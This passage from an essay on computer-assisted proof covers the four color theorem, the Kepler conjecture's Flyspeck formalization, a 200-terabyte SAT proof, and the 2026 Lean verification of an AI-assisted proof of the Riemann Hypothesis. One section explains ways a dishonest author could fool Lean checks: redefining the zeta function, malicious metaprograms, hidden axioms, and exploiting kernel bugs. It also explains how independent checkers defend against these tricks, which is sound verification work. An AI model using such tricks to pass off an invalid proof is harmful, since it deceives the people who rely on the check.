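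This leads to the first of Duede and Davey's two claims, that people can get a priori mathematical knowledge directly from a computer's output only if the computation is mathematically transparent to them. An opaque system can give them at most inductive grounds for believing a result, unless it also produces something they can check for themselves.

Duede and Davey's example of a checkable output is a cap set. Here, a cap set is a collection of eight-digit strings, made from the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three different strings add up, digit by digit, to multiples of 3. The largest known one contained 496 strings until a search that used a language model to write programs found one with 512. The set is a certificate, so people can check it without knowing how the model arrived at its programs. They say that a mathematician can do this easily. But 512 strings form 130,816 pairs, and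 for each pair there is exactly one third string that the collection must not contain. Unless the set's symmetry shortens the work, most people would write a short program to check it.

The second claim covers proofs that people cannot check by hand. Suppose a language model stores an enormous proof on a disk as a series of elementary steps. Someone writes a program to check that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that each later step follows an accepted rule. This checker is transparent because its users could in principle say that it is now on inference 15,435 and is verifying an application of "if A then B, and A, so B." If it finds no errors, they know a priori that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true, even though no one could ever read the proof or understands how the model found it. If the model outputs only a claim to have a proof and cannot produce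 one, the users are in the same position as in the case of the genius.

If the second claim is right, anyone who ran a transparent checker on the 17 million lines of code for the Riemann Hypothesis would gain mathematical knowledge, however opaque the AI system that helped write the code. They would know only that the formal statement holds, and people still have to read that statement.

### Transparency or reliability

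People may trust a checker simply because it gets things right, whether or not its workings are transparent. *Grounds for trust* (2019) likewise offers reliability rather than transparency as the ground for trusting computer simulations, which also involve too many steps for anyone to follow.

On Duede and Davey's account, a sealed chip that gave exactly the same answers as a good proof checker would provide only inductive grounds for believing them. If someone then opened the chip and found the familiar checking procedure inside, this transparency would give its users a much better reason to rely on it, even though the chip would be no more reliable than before.

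The difference shows most clearly in cases unlike any that people have tested. Suppose the network for reducibility makes no mistakes on a million randomly chosen configurations. One can then say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, the chance of even one error on the 1,482 configurations in Appel and Haken's published proof would be less than half a percent, provided those configurations resemble the random ones. But Appel and Haken did not choose theirs at random, and the network might fail on some feature that is rare in the test set and common in the proof. When a checker applies a known rule, that transparency is a reason to expect it to be reliable even on proofs unlike earlier ones, and a good record on old cases is a weak substitute.

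Still, transparency has limits. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a rule from Oscar Lanford, a mathematical physicist known for computer-assisted proofs. Lanford said that besides proving the program correct, one must understand how the computer rounds numbers and how its operating system works, "including how the time-sharing system works." Hardly anyone who runs a proof checker could meet this standard for the machine it runs on. Users may understand the checking procedure and perhaps the code, but below that they rely on hardware and software that have worked before.

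The bug in Lean's kernel in July 2026 was a missing check, so users who thought they knew what the kernel was doing at each step were mistaken. One can describe the kernel as transparent but faulty, or as less transparent than people believed. If it was less transparent, then the belief that a checker is transparent needs evidence, some of which comes from testing. The bug is compatible with Burge's account, since he never claimed that the entitlement was infallible. But his account seems to give no reason to run a second checker when there are no particular grounds for doubting the first. Running a second checker doesn't make the first more transparent. People do it to get better evidence that the answer is right.

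So both properties matter, and it seems less certain than Duede and Davey suggest that using a transparent checker gives purely a priori knowledge. Their practical advice still holds. A person who vouches for a machine-made proof should rely on the checker, not on the track record of the system that wrote it.

### Relying on other people

Most people who believe the four color theorem have never run any of the programs. In *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton says that he tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof, but not from first-hand knowledge. He knows Appel's son, and he writes that someone like Haken "deserves to be right" because he has heard Haken give earlier mathematicians four-fifths of the credit.

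Burge thinks that an a priori warrant can pass from one person to another. As Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge compares testimony to memory because he thinks both merely preserve a justification. In the terms that Duede and Davey take from Burge, a reader's proprietary warrant consists of the reasons directly available to her, and her extended warrant also includes the reasoning she depends on. The details of the calculation are part of only her extended warrant. Philosophers more commonly hold that testimony gives only empirical knowledge. If that is right, hardly any mathematician has purely a priori knowledge of more than a small part of mathematics, with or without computers.

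The classification of finite simple groups shows how much mathematicians can depend on one another. It is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Its proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about a hundred authors. Some of the work on individual exceptions used computers, but most of the proof is ordinary written argument. No one person had checked all of it when Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the project, announced in 1983 that it was complete.

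The proof was still missing a large part, on the quasithin groups, a technical class that needed separate treatment. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on them but had neither finished nor published it, and Gorenstein was misinformed about its state. Jean-Pierre Serre later recalled that when he asked specialists about the gap, they would tell him it was not a gap, just something no one had written up. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004, with two volumes of more than 1,200 pages.

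The usual defense of the classification is that somebody had followed each piece, but for those 21 years this was false for one of the pieces. A mathematician who cited the theorem in 1985 may have been entitled to do so, since the leading expert had announced it. On Burge's view, she would have had a default warrant and no reason to doubt it. But she did not know the theorem through its proof, because no complete proof existed for anyone to pass on by testimony. The theorem turned out to be true. A formal proof could not have had this problem in the same way, because a proof assistant would have listed the missing part as an assumption, even if its authors intended to write it later.

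John Hardwig had described this kind of dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or even judged all of it. If knowledge requires a person to have the evidence herself, nobody knew the result. Hardwig thought it more sensible to say either that people can know things through evidence that others hold, or that the group knows the result even though no single member does.

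Hardwig's *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) asks what makes it reasonable to rely on an expert. The expert must be honest, competent and careful, and must also know the limits of her knowledge. These are partly facts about character, so Hardwig concluded that much of what people know rests on the moral character of others. In the case of the quasithin gap, the last condition failed. Gorenstein could be honest and a good mathematician and still be wrong, because he thought he knew the state of Mason's work when he did not.

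Hardwig's conditions fit computers awkwardly, because a proof checker cannot be dishonest or overestimate itself, though the people who write it and report its output can. Those people can also give others the checker and the proof file to run. Readers in 1985 had no comparable way to test the classification. On this view, Tymoczko was right that people accept the four color theorem on trust, but wrong to treat such trust as something the computer introduced.

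### Having a warrant and understanding why

Except for Shanker, the philosophers in this dispute mostly disagree about what kind of warrant people have for the theorem. Tymoczko thought that mathematicians knew it empirically, and Burge thought that Appel and Haken knew it a priori. Either kind of knowledge is enough for asserting the theorem, but they differ in what someone who asserts it should be ready to defend. If Tymoczko is right, the machine's reliability is one of her reasons and she should be ready to defend it, whereas if Burge is right, she has to defend it only when someone gives her cause to doubt the machine.

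None of this explains why the theorem is true. Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, compares ways of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, making 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Or a computer can add the numbers one after another in a loop. The loop is fully transparent mathematically, and it gives the right answer. But the pairing also shows why the answer is 5,050, and it works just as well for the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

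The four color proof establishes that each configuration is reducible, but as *Explanation* (2023) observes, it does not seem to explain why they all are. Swart defended the proof by arguing that any proof by cases has the same fault. The logic is the same whether the cases are few enough to check in one's head or so many that only a computer can get through them. If Swart is right, the proof fails to explain because it works by cases, not because it uses a computer.

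Mathematicians want explanations as well as true theorems. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that if correctness alone does not give a proof its value, it is unclear how much a system that reliably generates correct proofs can accomplish. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) gives a recent example, OpenAI's machine-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow, with a suitable external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. People can have every reason to trust such a proof without having an illuminating explanation of how the singularity forms. They may find one later. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that even if nobody understands an AI-generated result when it first appears, a person can study it closely and explain its significance to others.

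## The Kepler conjecture and the separation of search from checking

Grocers stack oranges in layers, so that each orange rests in a hollow between the oranges below it. If the oranges were perfect balls of equal size and the stack went on forever, they would fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Johannes Kepler claimed in a 1611 booklet that no other arrangement is tighter. The Kepler conjecture is the precise claim that no packing of equal balls in three-dimensional space is denser than the grocers' arrangement, which mathematicians call the face-centered cubic packing.

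Thomas Hales and his former graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. Like the proof of the four color theorem, it combined a written argument with computer calculations too long for anyone to survey. The referees tried to check all of it and had to give up. Hales then organized a formal proof, which took more than a decade and used the output of several programs that nobody had to trust.

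### The proof of 1998

A packing has infinitely many balls, so the first task is to reduce the problem to a finite one. László Fejes Tóth proposed a way to do this in 1953 and was the first to suggest using a computer. Hales and Ferguson divided space into pieces around the balls. They showed that any packing denser than the grocer's would contain a ball with neighbors crowded around it in a way that the rest of the proof rules out.

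The version that Hales later formalized measures crowding with a score. Every ball has radius 1, so no two centers are closer than 2. A neighbor whose center is at distance 2 scores 1, and the score falls steadily to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that the neighbors of a ball never score more than 12 in total. In the grocer's stack, each ball touches exactly 12 others, and the next nearest centers are about 2.83 away and score 0, so the total is exactly 12. Because the stack reaches the limit exactly, rough estimates are not enough to prove the claim.

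An arrangement that scored more than 12 could be drawn as a graph, with a vertex for each neighbor and an edge between neighbors that are close together. Hales and Ferguson worked out many conditions that such a graph would have to meet, and called the graphs that meet them tame. One program listed about 5,000 candidates. A second program tested whether real balls could produce any of these graphs. It replaced the inequalities that the distances and angles would have to satisfy with simpler linear ones, and showed that these contradict one another. A third program proved about a thousand nonlinear inequalities that the rest of the argument depends on.

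As in the four color proof, the computer rules out a finite list of possible counterexamples one at a time. But Hales and Ferguson's programs worked with distances and angles, which a computer has to round, while Appel and Haken's reducibility programs worked with colorings, which it can represent exactly.

### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, asked Hales to submit the proof and assigned it to twelve referees, while most journals use no more than three. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led them. The journal had reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed a proof around 1990 and Hales had published counterexamples to it. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, the editor Robert MacPherson and his colleagues had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely, but MacPherson said they had failed.

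Most of the refereeing took place in a three-year seminar in Budapest. The referees reconstructed the reasoning behind the steps and tested particular claims, which were essentially correct every time. They could not do the same for all of the code. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues count more than 50,000 lines for Hales's calculations and 137,000 for Ferguson's, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the 1997 proof of the four color theorem. Hales had labeled his calculations, but some are still hard to find in the code. The programs also change the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and each change affects all the arithmetic that follows. The referees gave only a "passing glance" to the program that listed the graphs, although any graph missing from its output would have left a case out of the proof.

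By 2003 the panel had reported that it was 99 percent certain the proof was sound but could not verify all the calculations. Avigad writes in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the referees said they lacked the resources to review the code and "vouch for its correctness." The 99 percent expressed the confidence of experts who, according to Cambridge University Press, had checked many parts carefully and found no errors. Nobody had calculated it, whereas a guesser's chance of passing the cola test can be calculated.

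The journal planned to print a warning that the referees had not been able to check everything. It later dropped the warning, according to the blog post *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. The *Annals* published a version of the proof in 2005, and the full proof came out in another journal in 2006. A foreword there reported the reviewers' "strong degree of conviction" that the approach was essentially correct. The editors were vouching for what the reviewers believed and how they had reached that belief, which is less than vouching for the theorem.

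The *Annals* also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs, which appears on its *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a proof in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against rounding errors, programming mistakes and machine faults. The policy recommends "surveyable" code, meaning code that outsiders can easily confirm does essentially what its authors say. This is a much weaker standard than surveying a proof, and the code for the Kepler conjecture would have had trouble meeting even this one. Referees who follow the policy can vouch for the written argument and the care that went into the programs, but not for every result the programs produced.

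The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) put more weight on outside scrutiny, stating that independent researchers should be able to examine all relevant calculations, though each research community sets its own standards. A calculation may still be available without anyone having examined it.

### Flyspeck and its four parts

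In January 2003, while the publication of his paper was still undecided, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, a word built around the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler." The team finished on 10 August 2014. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) is the official account and lists 22 authors. Hales later estimated that the project took about 20 person-years and half a million lines of code, nearly all of it written in the proof assistant HOL Light.

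The first part is the written argument. Hales rewrote it as a book while the team was formalizing it, and revised it many times as problems came up. HOL Light takes about five hours to check this part on an ordinary processor. The resulting theorem states that the Kepler conjecture follows if three sets of calculations come out as claimed. It also spells out each claim, whereas a reader in 1998 had to work out from the papers and the code what each program was supposed to establish.

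The nonlinear inequalities took the most computing. Each has at most six variables, typically because a tetrahedron has six edges, and must hold throughout a range of values. The method, interval arithmetic, replaces a number with a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the claim is that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. In that range arctan x is at most 1.108, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.108 = −0.108, which is too low a bound to prove the claim. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives better bounds. On the left half arctan x is at most 0.983, so the difference is at least 0.017. On the right half the difference is at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392, so it is positive on the whole range.

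The hard part is finding good places to split. In Flyspeck, an ordinary program chose the splits and how many digits to keep, and HOL Light then proved the bounds on each piece. Both steps used a sharper method based on derivatives, which needs fewer splits. The second step was slow because HOL Light proved every sum and product as a small theorem instead of using the processor's rounded arithmetic. The team broke the inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones, and proving them took about 5,000 processor hours on Microsoft's cloud. A second run on other machines took about 9,370 processor hours and gave identical results.

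The classification of the tame graphs needed a different approach, because checking the graphs on a list does not show that the list is complete. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow therefore verified a program that generates the list, much as Gonthier verified his reducibility checker in Coq. They rewrote Hales's Java program in the proof assistant Isabelle, proved that the new version never discards a tame graph, ran it, and compared the output with Hales's list. The program may also keep graphs that are not tame, but this is harmless because a later step excludes them. For the revised proof, it went through about two billion graphs in a few hours, and the final list has 18,762 graphs.

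The work uncovered a bug that the referees had missed in their brief look at the original Java program. The bug was in a shortcut that exploited symmetry. The 1998 calculations never ran the faulty code, so their output was correct, but the bug caused an early draft of the revised proof to omit two graphs.

### A certificate from an untrusted solver

For each graph on the list, the proof has to show that a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Such systems are called linear programs, and fast commercial and free software for solving them has existed for decades. Hales and colleagues explain with a small example how HOL Light can use that software safely.

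Suppose two quantities x and y must satisfy x − √2·y ≤ π and x + y ≤ √35, where x is at least 5 and y is at least 0. Rounding each irrational number in the direction that loosens the constraint gives

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6.

If the looser system has no solution, neither does the original. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.704 and adding the second gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. But x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, so the left side is at least 8.52, which is a contradiction.

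The multiplier 0.704 is a certificate. Finding it takes some skill, or a good solver, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. A bad multiplier cannot lead to a false theorem. With 0.5 in place of 0.704, the sum is 1.5x + 0.29y ≤ 7.575, which x = 5 and y = 0 satisfy. No contradiction follows, so HOL Light proves nothing and someone has to look for a better multiplier.

The real systems are larger, but the procedure is the same. An outside solver computes approximate multipliers, and a second program adjusts them until the unwanted terms cancel exactly. For about half of the graphs, the first linear program did have a solution, because its inequalities were too loose an approximation. Another program then split the problem into cases, for instance by whether some distance was above or below a chosen value. This produced 43,078 linear programs, and HOL Light verified their certificates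 in about 15 hours. None of the helper programs belongs to the trusted base, since a mistake in any of them could only have left a case unproved.

### Auditing the trusted base

HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. Other researchers have examined it closely and formally verified much of what it does. The team also recorded the steps of the written argument and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate program in the same family. They write that this "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof." That claim can hold only for the part they replayed, which assumes the results of the three bodies of calculation.

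Joining the parts of the proof made the trusted base larger. HOL Light normally does not accept a theorem from another session without redoing its proof, but the inequalities came from many sessions running in parallel. The team combined them using a modified version that accepts an outside theorem if a digital fingerprint of its statement and all its definitions and axioms matches. An auditor has to check this modification as well.

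The graph classification is a bigger concern. The Isabelle proof relies partly on translating the program into ordinary code and running it, so the translation and the compiler also have to be right. The team then translated the statement of the result into HOL Light by hand and used it there as an assumption. Hales and colleagues call this hand translation "our single greatest vulnerability to error." They have a good argument, though, that a theorem about these graphs in one system must also hold in the other. No graph has more than fifteen vertices, so one could in principle write out the whole statement as a finite list of yes-or-no conditions, which mean the same in both systems. The remaining danger is that somebody copied a definition wrongly.

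Finally, a person still has to read the formal theorem to check that it states the Kepler conjecture. The theorem identifies a packing with the set of its centers, any two of which are at least 2 apart. It states that for every packing there is a number c such that, whenever r is at least 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² centers. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives an upper bound of π/√18 + c/r on the density. The c/r term allows for balls that stick out of the sphere, and it shrinks to zero as the sphere grows. The team chose this form to avoid defining volume in the statement. They also proved a list of familiar facts about the symbols it uses, such as that squaring √x gives x, as evidence that the definitions mean what readers expect.

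Mark Adams, a member of the team, set out how an outsider should audit the formal proof. The auditor runs the proof scripts to confirm that they produce the claimed theorem, reads the definitions behind it, and looks for added axioms. She also inspects the proof assistant, including how it displays formulas, because someone could alter the display to make a different theorem look like the Kepler conjecture. Adams writes that "the auditor must assume malicious intent," so she can't skip a check because an innocent mistake would be unlikely. Any trained user of the two proof assistants can do most of this, and only a small part requires a specialist in the mathematics.

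When the project finished, Hales said that the technology cut referees out of verification and that their opinion about the proof's correctness "no longer matters." The blog post that quotes him cautions that this assumes the formalization is right and the output faithfully reproduces what the program did. According to the more moderate 2017 paper, proof assistants largely remove the referees, but people still have to oversee the process.

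Hales went further in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2022), a critical look back at the project. He calls the hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project" and says that the graph classification badly needs redoing. He mainly regrets that the team verified a program that was not written to be verified. The formal definition of a planar graph was "whatever this algorithm generates," referring to an algorithm from around 1993. After the code had passed through three translations, Hales had to prove in HOL Light that this definition agreed with the ordinary one, which he found very unpleasant. In 2018 colleagues made an automated translation and estimated that HOL Light could check the classification itself in about 3,000 hours, but the work was unfinished when he wrote.

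Hales reports that at least three groups have checked every part of the proof: the team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Urban is one of the proof's 22 authors, so the referee seems to be the only outside checker of the three. Anyone else can repeat the check, since the code is public.

### The gap in the original proof

The earlier *Revision* describes the most significant error in the 1998 proof, which came to light while Hales was preparing the more detailed text for formalization. The neighbors of the central ball and the edges between them divide the surface of a sphere into regions, and the proof had to assume that each region's boundary was a simple polygon. If a region contained a separate cluster of balls, the proof moved the cluster as a rigid piece until it was close enough to the rest to form a new edge. But it did not account for the possibility that another ball, hidden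 from the cluster behind an edge, might block the move before the new edge formed.

The *Revision* takes about thirteen pages to show that no such ball can exist. So the original claim was true, but its justification was incomplete. The mistake was in the written part of the proof, like the known errors in Appel and Haken's. A person seems to have found it by writing out the details, before any proof assistant could reject the step. Part of the benefit of formalizing a proof may come from preparing it.

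Hundreds of smaller corrections followed during the formalization. Hales and colleagues do not claim to have verified the 1998 proof, because the formal proof uses a different division of space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and a completely different collection of inequalities. Their result establishes the theorem but leaves open whether the original papers and programs contain other mistakes. The referees' 99 percent certainty was about those papers, in which they had missed a real gap, though their more cautious phrase, "essential correctness," still seems fair.

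### A proof of 200 terabytes

People could still read and improve the written part of the Kepler proof, but nearly the whole proof in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) is the record of a computer search. A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can each be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Marijn Heule and his colleagues showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

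The first half of this result has an easy certificate, a coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, which a computer can check in a second. The second half is a claim about every possible coloring of the numbers up to 7,825, and the number of such colorings has more than 2,300 digits. The proof begins with the problem written as a list of clauses, each made of simple statements joined by "or." The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two of them: "3 is red or 4 is red or 5 is red" and "3 is blue or 4 is blue or 5 is blue." A coloring of the required kind would have to make all 18,944 clauses true.

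A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make such a list true, or deduces that there is none. Heule and his colleagues split the problem into a million cases, and those into billions of smaller ones, and ran solvers on 800 processor cores for about two days. The solvers found no coloring, and the new clauses they deduced and recorded along the way form a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues describe such a proof as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. The team published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof.

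Each step is still simple. Suppose the list contains the clauses "a or b" and "a or not b," and the solver gives "a" as the next clause. The checker assumes "not a." The first clause then forces "b" and the second forces "not b," which is a contradiction. So "a" must be true, and the checker adds it to the list.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) uses a complete proof that begins with this step. The list also contains "not a or b," "not a or c" and "not b or not c." Since a is true, the first gives b and the second gives c. The third rules out having both, so no assignment of true and false satisfies all five clauses. The proof about triples ends in the same way, after far more steps.

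Some steps in the larger proof don't follow from the clauses. For example, the solvers were allowed to assume that 2,520 is red, because if any suitable coloring exists, exchanging red and blue gives another, and 2,520 is red in one of the two. The proof format includes a rule for such steps, and a checker can also test these steps mechanically.

Heule and his colleagues had checked their proof, but with a program that nobody had proved correct. That program also had to do some searching, because the record listed each new clause but not the earlier clauses that justified it. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues moved this search out of the checker as well. A separate program, which no one needs to trust, finds the relevant clauses and lists them in the order the checker should use them. The checker then only has to follow instructions, and a working version takes 25 lines of Python. A fast version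 finished 280 test problems in 14 minutes, while a leading existing checker needed more than a day. They also formalized the method in Coq, proved that it never accepts a false claim, produced a program from that proof, and used it to verify the 200-terabyte proof.

This establishes that the clauses contradict one another. Somebody still has to confirm that they express the problem about triples, which is easy here because a few lines of code generate them. Leaving out a triple by mistake would not invalidate the impossibility result, since fewer restrictions only make coloring easier, but including three numbers that are not a Pythagorean triple could.

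Once people have good reason to trust the checker and the statement, they no longer need to trust whatever found the proof. The SAT solvers used elaborate rules of thumb to decide where to split the problem, and nobody had to show that these rules were sound. If a bug or a dishonest programmer had introduced a step that did not follow, the checker would have rejected the proof. The referees of the Kepler papers were in a much worse position, because they had to judge the programs that did the searching. But a checker of this kind still has to process every step, and few people have the equipment to repeat a check of 200 terabytes.

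## The 2026 proofs written with AI and checked by machine

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis takes up 61.6 gigabytes when written out in elementary steps, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*, while the proof about Pythagorean triples by Heule and his colleagues takes up almost 200 terabytes. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026, and within two days dozens of people had downloaded and compiled the files, so repeating the check was not a problem. But Heule and his colleagues had explained their method in a paper, while Alpöge released no paper and says he has not yet mastered the whole argument.

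### What Alpöge released

For s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯. Riemann extended it to the complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that all those other points have real part 1/2.

They determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x is at most √x · ln x / (8π) whenever x is above 2,657. This limit is about 1.1 million at a trillion, and it would also hold for numbers too large to check by counting.

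Alpöge published 14 archive files of Lean code and a four-page letter that describes the proof as a descendant of a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov was counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems, where a version of the hypothesis had already been proved. He built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for m of them, there are at most d/m solutions.

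The repeats make the bound good, and differentiating the polynomial reveals them. Nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the same way, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He says he found it in a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. In the extracts that thezvi gives, he credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, about √X lifts for a sum of length X.

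The sketch is suggestive but not evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". He expects the code to settle any doubt.

According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), Alpöge has apologized for the joke that a written version of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Several news reports state the figure as fact. The de Bruijn factor, a standard measure mentioned in Computational Complexity (2026), is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one. It can't be calculated here because there is no ordinary proof.

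Claude's number theory result in August had both a paper and a Lean version. Anthropic says Claude produced the Lean version with an employee, Eric Easley. In November, outsiders had only the Lean version.

### What each check could catch

On 20 November no outside mathematician had vouched for the result, and the Hindustan Times wrote that checking it could take weeks. It took about a day, partly because people had already worked out what to check. On 12 November Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarizes them as whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities addressed the same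 four points in their joint statement. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, published a log of his checks and updated it as they finished.

Compiling a Lean file includes running the kernel on its contents. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Compiling catches ordinary mistakes, such as a step that does not follow or a reference to a missing lemma, but it is a weak defense against a dishonest author. The placeholder `sorry` produces only a warning, and an added axiom produces no error. A Lean file can also contain metaprograms, which are code that runs while Lean processes the file. They normally save the author work, but a malicious one could interfere with the checking.

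Many of the later checks therefore used an export, a plain file of definitions and proof steps that contains nothing to run. People then had to confirm that the export came from the files Alpöge had published. According to Sutherland's log, an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61,570,595,788 bytes of the export exactly. This shows that nobody swapped or corrupted the proof on its way to the checkers. It is not evidence that the proof is correct, because rebuilding a false proof would also give an exact match.

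The next check compares the theorem with Mathlib's one-line statement of the hypothesis, which is that for every complex number s other than 1, if the zeta function is zero at s and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

An author could cheat without changing a word of this line by defining a function that equals 1 everywhere and naming it `riemannZeta`. That function would have no zeros, so the "hypothesis" about it would be true and trivial to prove. To rule this out, one has to compare the two statements and all the definitions they depend on. The program `comparator`, from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, does this. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), two independent comparison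 tools confirmed that the library's five main theorems match the statements they are supposed to prove.

Mathlib's definitions could still be wrong. But Loeffler and Stoll report that in their project on these functions they also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with that proof.

All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which noze names as `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Roughly, these let one treat statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal after grouping them into classes. A `sorry` would appear in the list of axioms as an extra entry, even if it were in a lemma millions of lines away from the theorem.

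### How independent the checkers were

All these checks rely on a kernel to reject bad steps, and in July Lean's kernel failed to do so. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain data type definitions. According to a release note from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit this fault even against comparator. A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found a different bug with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, so comparator was not affected, according to another release note from Lean (2026).

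Working from an export protects against the bug Hulin found, because an export contains no running programs. It does not protect against the Collatz trick, because the bad definition is part of the exported data. Catching that definition requires a checker without the same fault.

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, accepted the complete export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Lean's official kernel accepted all the files separately, and so did lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's version of the kernel written in Lean. De Moura points out that lean4lean copies the official kernel's treatment of the data types involved in the July bug, and that it had the same fault. Its acceptance therefore adds little independent confirmation on that part of the logic.

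Nanoda is more independent, and it caught every further mistake found in the official kernel after the Collatz episode. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, had helped the Lean FRO search for those mistakes with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. Their search helped strengthen the kernel that would check Alpöge's proof.

Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs of their own correctness, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO reports that nanoda has such a proof too, which is hard to reconcile with the bug it had in the summer. All such proofs must assume something that Lean's logic cannot itself prove. A program that never accepts a contradiction in Lean's logic can exist only if that logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent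 logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

The length of Alpöge's proof is another, simpler reason to doubt that it exploits a hidden flaw in the kernel. Once a kernel has accepted a contradiction, any statement follows from it in a line or two. Someone who had found such a flaw would not need 17 million lines, although he might add them to hide it.

When Sutherland updated his log on the afternoon of 22 November, the official kernel had not finished two long runs, a check of the complete export and an end-to-end check. It had already accepted each file separately, so the main error it could still find was a mismatch between files, such as one file using a stronger form of a lemma than another file proves. Such a mismatch was unlikely because Nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the complete export. None of the finished checks had found an error.

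Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of an error was approximately zero. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct". Both were giving judgments rather than calculated probabilities, as the Kepler referees did with their 99 percent, but by 22 November several programs had processed every step of this proof.

### What the certification covers

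Alpöge claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and his library also proves the version for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are made by multiplying the terms of the zeta series by certain repeating patterns of numbers, and they help mathematicians count, for example, the primes that end in 7. Sutherland's checks covered this version, but the joint statement certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge says only that he expects a proof for still wider families of functions "with more time". Many published theorems assume some form of the generalized hypothesis, and a mathematician who wants to drop that assumption from her theorem has to check which form she used.

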